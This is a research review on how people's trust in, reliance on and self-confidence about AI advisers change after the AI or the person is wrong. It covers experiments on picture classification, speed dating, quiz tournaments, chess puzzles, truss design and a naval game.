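None of the three studies measured a change in trust. In the third, general trust in AI was only weakly related to accepting the suggestion (r = 0.15). Failure seems to have made people more likely to accept it largely by making them doubt themselves. Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. Lin, Kim and Tong (2022) found that diabetes patients relied more on an algorithm's advice after their own mistakes (cited in Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*). A doctor who learns she was wrong might likewise accept the aid's next suggestion more readily, even if her opinion of the aid has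 not changed.

### When the person wrongly overrides the AI

Suppose instead that the doctor sticks with her diagnosis of bronchitis and then learns that the aid was right. She may trust the aid more, regret her choice, blame herself, or decide that the aid got lucky, and she may do several of these at once.

The evidence is strongest for increased trust. Trust rose by 1.6 points in the picture experiment, and people also seem to notice results when they have not used the advice. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, participants changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy after 33% of the questions on which they had not used the AI and 30% of those on which they had. These figures combine the AI's successes and errors, so they do not isolate mistaken overrides.

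The evidence on regret is weaker. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, asked 212 people to imagine buying an airline ticket, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares, each time with a bad result. In some versions they had rejected advice that proved right, and in others they had followed advice that proved wrong. The advice came from either an AI or a human expert, and regret did not differ overall between the two. But answers to the two questions that made up the regret score agreed poorly, and imagined regret over a jacket may not resemble a doctor's regret over a patient.

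Participants were much more willing to use the same adviser again after rejecting good advice than after following bad advice. This is consistent with a mistaken override leaving trust intact. But the two cases also differed in whether the advice was right, so the result doesn't show that rejecting it made any difference.

One of the two regret questions was about how responsible the person felt for the result, so the score mixes regret with self-blame. More direct evidence on self-blame comes from the opposite situation, in which people follow bad advice. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Why you should stop following other people’s bad advice* (2025), Kaitlin Woolley and Sunita Sah found that people felt more to blame when they had followed such advice against their own judgement than when they had trusted their instincts. If the same holds for AI, the doctor would blame herself less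 for a mistaken override than for abandoning a right answer on the aid's advice. This is conjecture, since the research was not specifically about AI.

The idea that people dismiss the AI's success as luck is also conjecture, although it would fit some of their behaviour. In the experiment by Gill and colleagues, participants played many rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In each round, they made a provisional choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation, kept or switched their choice, and then learned how both options would have turned out. The result affected what they did next if they had accepted the advice, but if they had rejected it, they tended to reject it again whatever the result.

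A player who thought the algorithm had been lucky would behave this way, and that is reasonable to think in rock-paper-scissors. A player who enjoyed making their own choices, or had got into the habit of ignoring the advice, would do the same. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask people after each mistaken override whether they attribute the AI's correct answer to skill or luck, and check whether trust rises less among those who say luck.

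*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) offers weak evidence that dismissing an AI's advice once makes people less open to it later. It examines cases in which an AI contradicted a view that a participant held with at least 90% confidence, and the participant barely changed it. On the next task, participants changed their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and the advice they received reduced this gap to 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = .18). Much of the original gap may therefore come from people who rarely change their minds.

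Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, became reluctant to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. A person who has just wrongly overridden an AI may therefore think somewhat better of it and still override it next time.

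### Trust drifts towards the AI's accuracy

As people see an AI succeed and fail over a series of decisions, their trust should come to roughly match how often it is right. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, tested this with 30 participants who played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A simulated monitor switched on a warning light if it classified a glass as faulty, and the participant chose to pass the glass or examine it. They then saw the glass's true condition and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Each participant inspected 30 glasses with each of seven monitors, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

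After one glass, trust did not differ significantly between the monitors. After five, more accurate monitors had higher average trust ratings. The ratings did not change significantly between the 25th glass and the 30th. Trust rose for monitors that were right more than 70% of the time and fell for less accurate ones. That threshold is close to the 74% break-even point implied by the averages from the picture experiment.

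Participants could not see the glass before deciding, so they had no answer of their own to compare with the monitor's. The drift therefore shows how people respond to a success rate alone, without crediting the monitor for correcting them or regretting that they overrode it. Reliance followed trust only loosely. Participants who gave a monitor the lowest trust rating still followed it 46.5% of the time over the last five glasses. Because there were only two options, doing the opposite of what a 30% accurate monitor advised would have been correct 70% of the time.

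Newer experiments also find that people learn from an AI's record. Jones and colleagues measured students' reliance on a chat assistant as the share of disagreements in which they adopted its view. When the assistant always argued for the correct answer and students saw that answer after each conversation, this share rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, participants guessed whether the AI was right. When the AI's confidence matched its accuracy reasonably well, their guesses improved from 62% correct in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. When the confidence signals were reversed, guesses still improved from 42% to 69%.

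Estimates drift on average, but some people's do not change at all. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, participants who changed their estimate at least once began each task an average of about 31 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy and finished it 21 points away. Those who never changed their estimate in 30 questions began and finished about 30 points away, even though they had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's.

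Experience with one task also affects trust in the next, even though the AI's accuracy in this experiment differed between tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that a participant who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who has seen an AI correct their grammar well can therefore have somewhat more trust in it as a travel planner before it has planned a trip for them.

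## When the AI is wrong and the person was right

Suppose the doctor's first diagnosis, bronchitis, is correct, and the aid suggests pneumonia. If she keeps her answer, she makes a justified override. If she switches, the aid has misled her. The aid makes the same mistake either way, but participants in the picture experiment lost 3.7 points of trust after a justified override and 5.0 after being misled. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to outcome bias.

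### What each outcome reveals about the AI

Whether the doctor correctly overrides the aid or is misled by it, she learns that it can fail on a case she could have solved alone. If she overrode it, she also knows that she was able to reject bad advice, so she lost little more than time. A doctor who was misled knows that the aid can be wrong in a way she finds convincing.

That difference affects how useful the aid is to her. Say they disagree on 100 cases, of which the aid gets 60 right and she gets 40 right. If she accepts 70% of the good advice and 10% of the bad, the aid corrects 42 of her answers and spoils 4, a net gain of 38. If she accepts 70% of both, it still corrects 42 but spoils 28, and the net gain falls to 14 even though the aid is just as accurate. Being misled is some evidence that she can't filter out its mistakes, while a justified override is some evidence that she can.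 So if trust means believing that the AI will help, being misled should reduce trust more than a justified override does, even without outcome bias.

If the doctor overrides the aid and is right, she may also become more confident in her own diagnoses. That would make her more likely to override the aid again, even if her trust in it had barely changed. If she follows its wrong advice, she may doubt her ability to judge advice and may become angry.

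### After following advice that made an answer worse

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) tracked people across a series of decisions. Their 1,511 online participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. The participants saw each person's age and race, the couple's ratings of each other and a score for their shared interests. They judged 12 couples alone, then reviewed the same couples with an AI's predictions and could revise their answers. Some participants also learned after each couple whether there had been a second date. The AI was right about 79% of the time on couples outside its training data.

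Ahn and colleagues measure reliance, using the weight of advice, though they call it behavioural trust. Following the AI could make a prediction worse. Suppose a participant gives a couple a 30% chance of meeting again, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and moves to 50%. If the couple don't meet again, the participant's error has grown from 30 percentage points to 50.

Among participants who received feedback, those who followed the AI closely on one couple tended to follow it more closely on the next. This tendency weakened or reversed when the AI's prediction had been worse than their own (p < .001), and their next prediction was less accurate (p < .001). Ahn and colleagues link the lower accuracy to the loss of trust, because the AI predicted better on average and people who relied on it less gave up useful help.

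Lost trust may not explain all of the later inaccuracy, though. Participants without feedback couldn't know that the AI had misled them, and their reliance on it did not drop afterwards. Yet their next predictions also seemed to get worse, by slightly less than a third as much as those of participants with feedback, but this result just missed significance (p = .053). Ahn and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. They cover only predictions for the next couple, so they can't show how long the drop in reliance lasts.

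Overall, feedback made people rely on the AI more, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both of the study's experiments, even though it let them see the AI's mistakes. It also made their reactions more extreme. The share of answers that moved away from the AI's prediction rose from 3.2% to 6.6%, and the share that moved past it (for example, from 30% to 80% when the AI suggested 60%) rose from 8.5% to 21.3%. Moving away from the prediction or very far past it reduced accuracy on average, which may be why feedback improved accuracy only slightly, and significantly in only one of the two experiments.

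### A quiz tournament with AI teammates

The speed-dating participants were not experts, and their AI could only advise them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. The agents' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. Each team picked two agents, known only by nicknames such as Magicarp, so players had to judge the agents by the performance they had seen.

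In one part of the game, a moderator read out clues that got easier, and any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost 5 points and shut the whole team out of the question. An AI player could therefore lose a question that its human teammates would have got right, and they could not override it. They could only mute it between questions, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the match.

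One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An agent interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka", with a stated confidence of 90%. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. This is only one anecdote, but it fits Li and Steyvers's finding that people learn a lot from an AI's confident mistakes.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points per match by muting their agents than Gor and colleagues estimate they would have scored with the agents left active. These teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfectly timed muting. The exception was a strong human team that muted its agents too readily. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it, and teams muted up to 30% more on topics that were hard for agents, such as music and spatial reasoning.

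When teams muted an AI agent, they did so at the ideal time in only 9% of cases. They were too late in 73% and too early in 18%. Teams that muted too early did so 9.8 questions too soon on average, about half of a 20-question match. Gor and colleagues suggest that a few early mistakes led teams to give up on agents that would still have been useful.

The late mutings are weaker evidence of misplaced trust, because the ideal moment was the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most points. A team that judges an agent by its performance has to see it fail before muting it, so it will usually be late by this standard. The exact timings also need some caution. Gor and colleagues report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit their other figures. If 18% of mutings were 9.8 questions early and the rest were on time, the average would be only 1.8 questions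 early, and the late mutings would shift it later.

Teams that muted an agent still saw its suggestions in the other part of the game, where they answered three-part bonus questions. The human players first agreed on an initial answer, then saw both agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before choosing the team's final answer. The initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent and 81.7% for the final answers.

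The table below shows how often teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one (over-reliance) or failed to adopt a right answer from an agent (under-reliance).

| Team's initial answer | What the agents did | Cases | Mistake | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All cases | 666 | Over-reliance | 1.7% |
| Right | At least one agreed with the team | 604 | Over-reliance | 0.5% |
| Right | Neither agreed with the team | 62 | Over-reliance | 12.9% |
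| Wrong | All cases with a correction available | 998 | Under-reliance | 3.9% |
| Wrong | One repeated the team's mistake, the other was right | 31 | Under-reliance | 64.5% |
| Wrong | Neither repeated the team's mistake | 967 | Under-reliance | 2.0% |

The overall rate of over-reliance is low partly because both agents agreed with the team's right answer in many of the 666 cases, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The rate was 4.5% in the 245 cases where the agents disagreed with each other and at least one must have been wrong. It was highest, at 12.9%, when neither agent supported the team, but that is only eight mistakes in 62 cases.

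An agent did far more harm when it repeated the team's wrong answer. This happened in 31 cases, which accounted for about 20 of the tournament's 39 missed corrections. Teams that had been confident in their initial answer rejected the correct alternative in 81% of these cases, compared with 30% for unsure teams, though these figures come from only 21 and 10 cases.

Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe. But relying on agreement was often sensible. In 604 cases the team was right and at least one agent agreed, while an agent repeated the team's mistake in only 31 of the cases where a correction was available. When two players give the same answer to an open-ended question, they are usually both right, so a team that trusts agreement will do well most of the time but occasionally stick to a shared mistake.

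Players' own knowledge was their best protection against bad advice. When a team revised its answer and the agents disagreed, it relied on its own knowledge about three quarters of the time and was right in 91% of those cases. Teams that relied on the agents' stated confidence were right in only 55% of about 11 cases. Teams also improved with practice. Over the tournament, the share of disagreements in which they picked the right agent rose from 27% to 75%.

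Teams reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the agents were right at first. This almost never happened in the picture experiment, which had only two options. An agent's explanation of a wrong answer can contain a useful clue for the team to discuss. Some of these teams, though, may have had a player who knew the answer from the start but at first failed to persuade the others.

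The tournament did not include trust ratings, so its results show how experts used agents after seeing them fail, but not how much each failure reduced trust. The question writers also targeted known weaknesses of AI systems, and experts can recognise a wrong answer more often than most users can.

### Errors on questions the person finds easy

A mistake can damage trust more if the person finds the question easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this with people who searched for targets using an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

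In both experiments, seeing the aid fail on easy trials led people to trust it less and disagree with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed its help. They also performed worse overall than people whose aid had failed only on difficult trials. The type of error made little difference.

People probably judge an AI's harder skills by its easier ones because this works for other people. Someone who can't add two small numbers is unlikely to be good at calculus. An AI system can fail at easy tasks and still do well at harder ones, an uneven pattern that researchers call a "jagged frontier". But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people assume an AI's different abilities are highly correlated, even after they have seen evidence against it.

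Trust also depends on how an answer is wrong. *Human Learning about AI* (Raux and Dreyfuss, 2024) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot gave parenting advice that was sometimes useless. Useless answers reduced trust and continued use more when they did not resemble what a person might have said, although these answers were no less informative than the others.

Mistakes on easy tasks are also easier to notice. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to errors by automated systems, links the loss of trust to how much an error stands out and how far it departs from what the user expected. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has a broken arm can tell without feedback that "pneumonia" is wrong.

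The common intuition that an easy mistake is worse evidence than a hard one holds only if good systems almost never fail on easy cases. Suppose the doctor thinks an aid is equally likely to be good or mediocre. If a good aid gets 1% of easy cases wrong and a mediocre one 10%, a single easy mistake lowers the chance that her aid is good from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9%. But if a good aid gets 5% of easy cases wrong, the chance falls only to 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or 33%. On hard cases, where a good aid might be wrong 20% of the time and a mediocre one 50%, a mistake lowers the chance from 50% to 29%, which makes it slightly worse evidence than an easy mistake at the 5% rate.

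*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 577 US participants, who watched an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from another person's written instructions. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and win 50 cents if it succeeded. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

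Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .16). Their general expectations of AI fell more after errors on easy diagrams, but this result is weak because its p-value of .036 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07.

A small effect on bids remains possible, because Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors clearly bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result would make sense if people who follow AI already expect it to fail at simple things.

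The experiments from 2006 and 2026 also differ in ways that could explain their different results. Madhavan and colleagues' participants searched for the targets themselves, so they could compare the aid's failure with their own success. The participants in the diagram study watched a tool fail at tasks someone else had requested. They also saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept odd failures if they can tell where to expect them. For instance, people don't trust calculators less because they can't hold a conversation. The 2026 result therefore counts against a general rule that errors on easy tasks drive people away, but it is weaker evidence about how people react when they know the right answer and see an AI get it wrong.

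### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it fail

Dietvorst and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that people give up on algorithms too quickly, an effect they named "algorithm aversion". Their five studies in 2015 had 2,367 participants. In the basic version, people used application data to forecast how well business students had done. During 15 practice forecasts, they saw their own results, a statistical model's results, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus on ten more students would depend entirely on their own forecasts or entirely on the model's.

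Other versions asked participants where US states rank by number of airline passengers, or had them choose between the model and another person. The model was more accurate on average in every version. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not.

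Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares groups that had seen no results with groups that had seen only the model's results or only the person's.

| Study | Model, no results seen | Model, its results seen | Person, no results seen | Person, their results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airlines, own forecasts | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
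| Airlines, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

In all four studies, seeing the model's results significantly lowered participants' confidence in it when the researchers included those who had seen both the model's and the person's results. Participants who saw a person's results became significantly less confident in that person only if it was someone other than themselves.

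Some of the lost confidence in the model was justified, because people had expected far too much. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no results thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17 right themselves. The actual figures were 6 and 2. Participants who had seen the model's results expected it to get about 15 right, and those who had seen their own results expected to get about 8 right. Seeing results roughly halved both estimates, so people did not simply ignore their own errors.

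Participants' bets are harder to justify. After seeing the model's results, they were about as confident in its forecasts as in the human ones, but most still bet on the human. Even so, "abandonment" can be too strong a word. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, most still bet on it after seeing its results (55%, compared with 63% of those who had not seen them).

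Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may explain part of this preference. If a person will correct a mistake and a model will repeat it, the same error gives more reason to expect further errors from the model. All-or-nothing thinking may also contribute. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews earlier research in which people who believed that automation either works perfectly or not at all lost more trust after errors. High expectations alone did not predict the loss.

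The strongest contrary evidence comes from Ahn and colleagues' speed-dating experiments. They also used an AI that was better than most participants and let people see its mistakes, but overall the feedback increased reliance. In Yu and colleagues' study, participants saw the factory monitors fail but still came to trust them more if the monitors were right more than 70% of the time.

The difference may be due to how much control participants had. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to let the algorithm make all of their forecasts or none, whereas the speed-dating participants could take as much of each prediction as they liked. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who works with an AI teammate usually has at least that much control.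 But control can't fully explain the difference, because *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites experiments in which people relied less on algorithmic advice after seeing it fail, even when it outperformed human judgement.

In the diagram study, people reacted to errors less than they should have. The prize was 50 cents, so a tool that succeeds 90% of the time was worth 45 cents to use, and one that succeeds 50% of the time was worth 25. Participants who had seen one failure in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21, so bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's apparent value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have expected a different success rate from the one they had watched. Still, the small drop doesn't look like an overreaction to errors.

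A failure may also damage trust in the human instead of the AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. They trusted the technician less after a failure, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed from each other. The participants were also judging someone else's mistake and had not given up a right answer of their own.

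## When both are wrong, and how users divide the blame

Suppose the doctor first diagnoses bronchitis, the aid's output is pneumonia, and the patient turns out to have a clot in the lung. Both are wrong, and how the doctor's trust in the aid changes depends on how she explains the two mistakes.

A user who judges the aid only by its result should lose as much trust after a shared error as after any other error. In the picture experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust fell by an average of 4.2 points after shared errors. But the user's own mistake may persuade her that the case was hard, and she should then lose less trust in the aid. The evidence for this is mixed. In the second pharmacy experiment, trust fell less after one kind of shared error than after a mistaken challenge, but the similar difference in the picture experiment was marginal.

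When both are wrong, a user may blame herself and keep relying on a poor aid, as people often did in an experiment with chess puzzles. She may instead blame the aid to protect her opinion of herself.

| How she explains a joint error | Trust in the AI | Self-confidence | Reliance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI failed | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| The question was hard | Falls less | Little change | Little change |
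| "It was my fault" | Little change | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| "It was the AI's fault" | Falls most | Little change | Falls most |

More than one of these explanations can apply, because trust and self-confidence can fall together. Say the doctor's trust in the aid is 60 out of 100 and her confidence in herself is 55. After a joint error, her trust drops to 56 and her self-confidence to 45, so the gap between them grows from 5 points to 11. If people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, as older automation studies found, she will rely on the aid more even though she trusts it less. A trust rating alone therefore isn't enough to predict how a joint error will affect reliance.

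### Chess puzzles with a changing AI

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 100 participants three practice chess puzzles and then 30 more, each asking for the best next move. Participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. They then learned whether their final move was good, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), a companion publication, describes the procedure.

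For one group, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% during the experiment. For the other, it rose from 20% to 80%.

Chong and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in themselves when the AI performed poorly. Participants' self-confidence, rather than their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. The researchers conclude that people often wrongly blame themselves and "enter a vicious cycle of relying on a poorly performing AI".

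In this cycle, a player would accept a bad suggestion, learn that the move was bad, and decide that she is worse at chess than she thought. She would then be more willing to accept the AI's move on the next puzzle. With an AI that is right only 20% of the time, that move would probably be bad too, giving her another reason to doubt herself. Her opinion of the AI may also be falling, but that wouldn't stop the cycle if her self-confidence determines whether she accepts its advice.

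Her self-blame is partly reasonable, because recognising a bad suggestion is a chess skill and she made the final move. But she learns very little from the result about the move she first chose. A chess position can have several good moves and many bad ones, so her own move could have been good or bad. Participants received feedback only on the final move, whether it was the AI's or their own, so they often couldn't tell that both moves were bad.

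The main results compare periods of good and poor AI performance, so they don't give the average change in confidence after a joint error. Researchers could calculate it from the published data, which include the quality of each participant's first move, the rank of the AI's suggestion among the possible moves, and both confidence ratings after every puzzle.

### A model of two kinds of confidence

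Chong and colleagues used a quantitative model alongside the experiment to examine how good and bad experiences change each kind of confidence, and how these changes affect the next decision. Hu, Akash and colleagues (2019) describe one such model in *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust During Human-Machine Interactions*, treating trust as a function of the person's experience, the trust they have accumulated so far and a bias in what they expect.

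One simple way to combine these influences, for confidence in either the AI or oneself, is:

new confidence = old confidence + a(experience - old confidence) + b(accumulated confidence - old confidence) + c(expectation - old confidence)

Experience is 1 after a good result and 0 after a bad one. The weights a, b and c set how strongly each influence affects confidence. Suppose a person's confidence is 0.60, their accumulated confidence is 0.65 and their expectation is 0.70, with a = 0.10, b = 0.10 and c = 0.05. A bad result lowers their confidence to 0.55, and a good one raises it to 0.65. The accumulated confidence and the expectation make the loss slightly smaller because both are above the current level.

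Self-blame gives a bad result more weight in self-confidence than in confidence in the AI. Suppose a player starts at 0.60 on both, and only experience changes them. If the weight is 0.10 for herself and 0.02 for the AI, five bad results in a row reduce her self-confidence to 0.35 but her confidence in the AI only to 0.54. She now thinks the AI is better than she is, although she has seen nothing to suggest it.

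These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the cycle occurs as long as people lose confidence in themselves faster than in the AI, even if no one is impressed by a poor AI.

### The bridge-design experiment

The same laboratory ran a similar experiment on trusses, the frameworks of connected bars that support many bridges (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022, *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*). The participants were 100 mechanical engineering students from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. In each of 30 problems, they chose a change to make a truss stronger for its weight, then chose again after seeing an AI's suggestion. They gained 5 points if the final change helped and lost 5 if it didn't, and a high total earned a prize.

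After each problem, the students rated their own and the AI's skill at designing trusses, from "very bad" to "very good". After 20 problems, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for half the students and rose from 20% to 80% for the rest.

The results in Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* differed from the chess study's in two ways. First, the AI's accuracy initially had no effect on the students' self-confidence, but their self-confidence fell when the AI got better or worse. Second, both kinds of confidence affected whether students accepted the AI's suggestions. They accepted more when they were confident in the AI and fewer when they were confident in themselves.

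The first 20 problems make a good test of self-blame, because half the students had a good AI and half had a poor one:

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence before the first problem (0–1) | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Self-confidence during problems 16–20 (0–1) | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Mean score of students' own first choices (-100 to 100) | -36 | -34 |

A score of -36 means that students chose correctly on their own about 32% of the time, and -34 means about 33%. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, both were wrong on about 14% of problems with the good AI and 54% with the poor one. Students with the poor AI would therefore have faced joint errors about four times as often, but their self-confidence fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.06 in the other group. If joint errors caused much self-blame, the difference in lost self-confidence should have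 been larger.

Students with lower self-confidence relied more on the poor AI, which fits one part of the cycle. This relationship was already present before the first problem, so bad advice alone does not explain their low self-confidence. Self-confidence was also mostly unrelated to ability in this group, so these students were not clearly the weaker designers. With the good AI, self-confidence had no significant relationship with overall reliance.

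Chong and colleagues also suggest that students were overconfident, because their self-confidence was higher than their measured ability. This is hard to judge. The paper converts the ability scores to 0.18 and 0.17 on the 0–1 scale, but a direct conversion gives 0.32 and 0.33. Also, a student who rates herself "neutral", which counts as 0.5, may not mean that she is right half the time.

Self-blame affected how much users relied on a poor AI in one task but was hard to find in the other. The chess and bridge tasks differ in too many ways to say why.

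### Self-serving bias

Self-serving bias, the habit of blaming failures on something else, predicts that when a doctor and an aid are both wrong, the doctor will blame the aid rather than herself. Her trust in it would fall sharply, she would remain confident in herself, and she would be more likely to override the aid next time.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out that blaming an AI, unlike blaming a person, doesn't risk subjecting someone innocent to punishment or criticism. The paper cites earlier research in which people tended to blame AI when it was in their own interest.

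Participants in the picture experiment lost trust in the algorithm after joint errors. This neither confirms nor rules out this bias, because they would also have lost trust if they had only noticed that the algorithm was wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask about blame or measure self-confidence after each error. The chess study did measure self-confidence, and its results favoured self-blame.

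*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites earlier research on how people assign responsibility. After good results, people tended to divide it between the human and the AI. After bad results, they tended to assign it to only one of them, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI.

### What might decide where the blame goes

Users who blame themselves for a shared error may rely more on the AI afterward, depending on whether they expect the cause to last. In the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of attribution, which *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* applies to technology, people ask who or what was responsible for a failure and whether the cause is likely to last. A doctor who blames her error on being tired has little reason to depend on the AI the next day, but if she decides she is no good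 at lung cases, she may defer to it on every lung case from then on. Similarly, blaming the AI's error on a blurred scan should damage her trust less than concluding that it can't read scans.

Who makes the final choice probably also affects how users divide the blame. In both the chess and bridge experiments, participants made the final decision, which gave them a reason to feel responsible for a bad result. Users would have less reason to feel responsible if the AI acted without asking them. But a doctor who follows bad advice after a wrong first answer may regret it less than if the aid had led her to abandon the right answer, because she has not gone against her better judgement. No experiment considered here varies who makes the final choice and then measures both trust and self-confidence after joint errors.

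A joint error could be easier to forgive when the question is hard. Ding, Pan and colleagues, in *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*, assume that people first form an impression of how hard a task is, then use it to estimate both their own chance of success and the AI's. If the task looks harder, both estimates fall. After each result, people revise their opinion of the AI's ability. The model predicted with an average accuracy of 97.6% when the 21 participants in a task with moving balls would follow the AI.

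The doctor's own mistake can also be evidence that a case was hard. Suppose half her cases are hard, and she gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, while the aid gets 95% and 60% right. If she was wrong, there is an 88% chance that the case was hard, so she should have expected the aid to be right only 64% of the time. If she was right, the case was probably easy, and she should have expected the aid to be right 86% of the time. An error by the aid is therefore less surprising when she was wrong too. If her trust falls by a tenth of the accuracy she should have expected, it drops 6.4 points when both were wrong and 8.6 points when only the aid was wrong.

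However, a joint error can be a worse sign of the aid's usefulness than an error the aid makes alone. Imagine two aids that are each right in 80 of 100 cases, while the doctor alone is right in 60. The first makes all its 20 errors in cases that she also gets wrong, so it can correct only 20 of her 40 mistakes. The second makes all its errors in cases that she gets right, so it can correct all 40. If she can easily spot and reject its bad advice, she should prefer the second aid and be less forgiving of joint errors.

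To divide the blame, a user needs to see that the aid was wrong too. If she and the aid gave different wrong answers and she kept her own, feedback on her final answer alone shows only her mistake. She may then blame herself and assume that the aid was right. If they gave the same wrong answer, the feedback shows that both were wrong, but before she gets it, their agreement can make her more certain of that answer. Quiz teams, for instance, often rejected a correct answer when one agent had repeated their mistake.

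An AI can change a person's confidence before any feedback arrives. In a randomised experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and the effect could last after the AI was no longer involved. For most of them, this could make self-confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with access to ChatGPT were 7.7 points more confident in their final decisions than students working alone (95% confidence interval, 4.4 to 11.0). Among those who had AI help, the more confident students also tended to accept more wrong advice (r = 0.29). A doctor who was wrong along with a confident AI may therefore have been unusually sure of her answer, which leaves more room for her self-confidence to drop.

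### Two AI advisers and a delayed result

When more than one AI gives advice, a person must decide which to blame, and a delay between decision and result makes this harder. Parakh and Feigh studied this problem with a naval battle game in which players used five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. Every minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft to use in defence, and another how many to use in attack. Players could follow or ignore both. They could watch the battle and the running score, but had to wait up to seven minutes for the final score.

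The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants, each of whom played six test games. Parakh and Feigh classified each game by how the player divided and timed the aircraft, and looked at what the player changed in the next game.

The defensive AI tended to recommend sending out several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, although players scored better when they launched defenders later and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less. A player who followed the defensive AI and lost therefore needed to change the defence.

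After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They made this switch less often after a good game, and the result of the game significantly affected changes in attack timing (p = .002). Players whose balanced defensive strategies had failed tended to stay close to them instead of moving towards the riskier ones that would have scored better.

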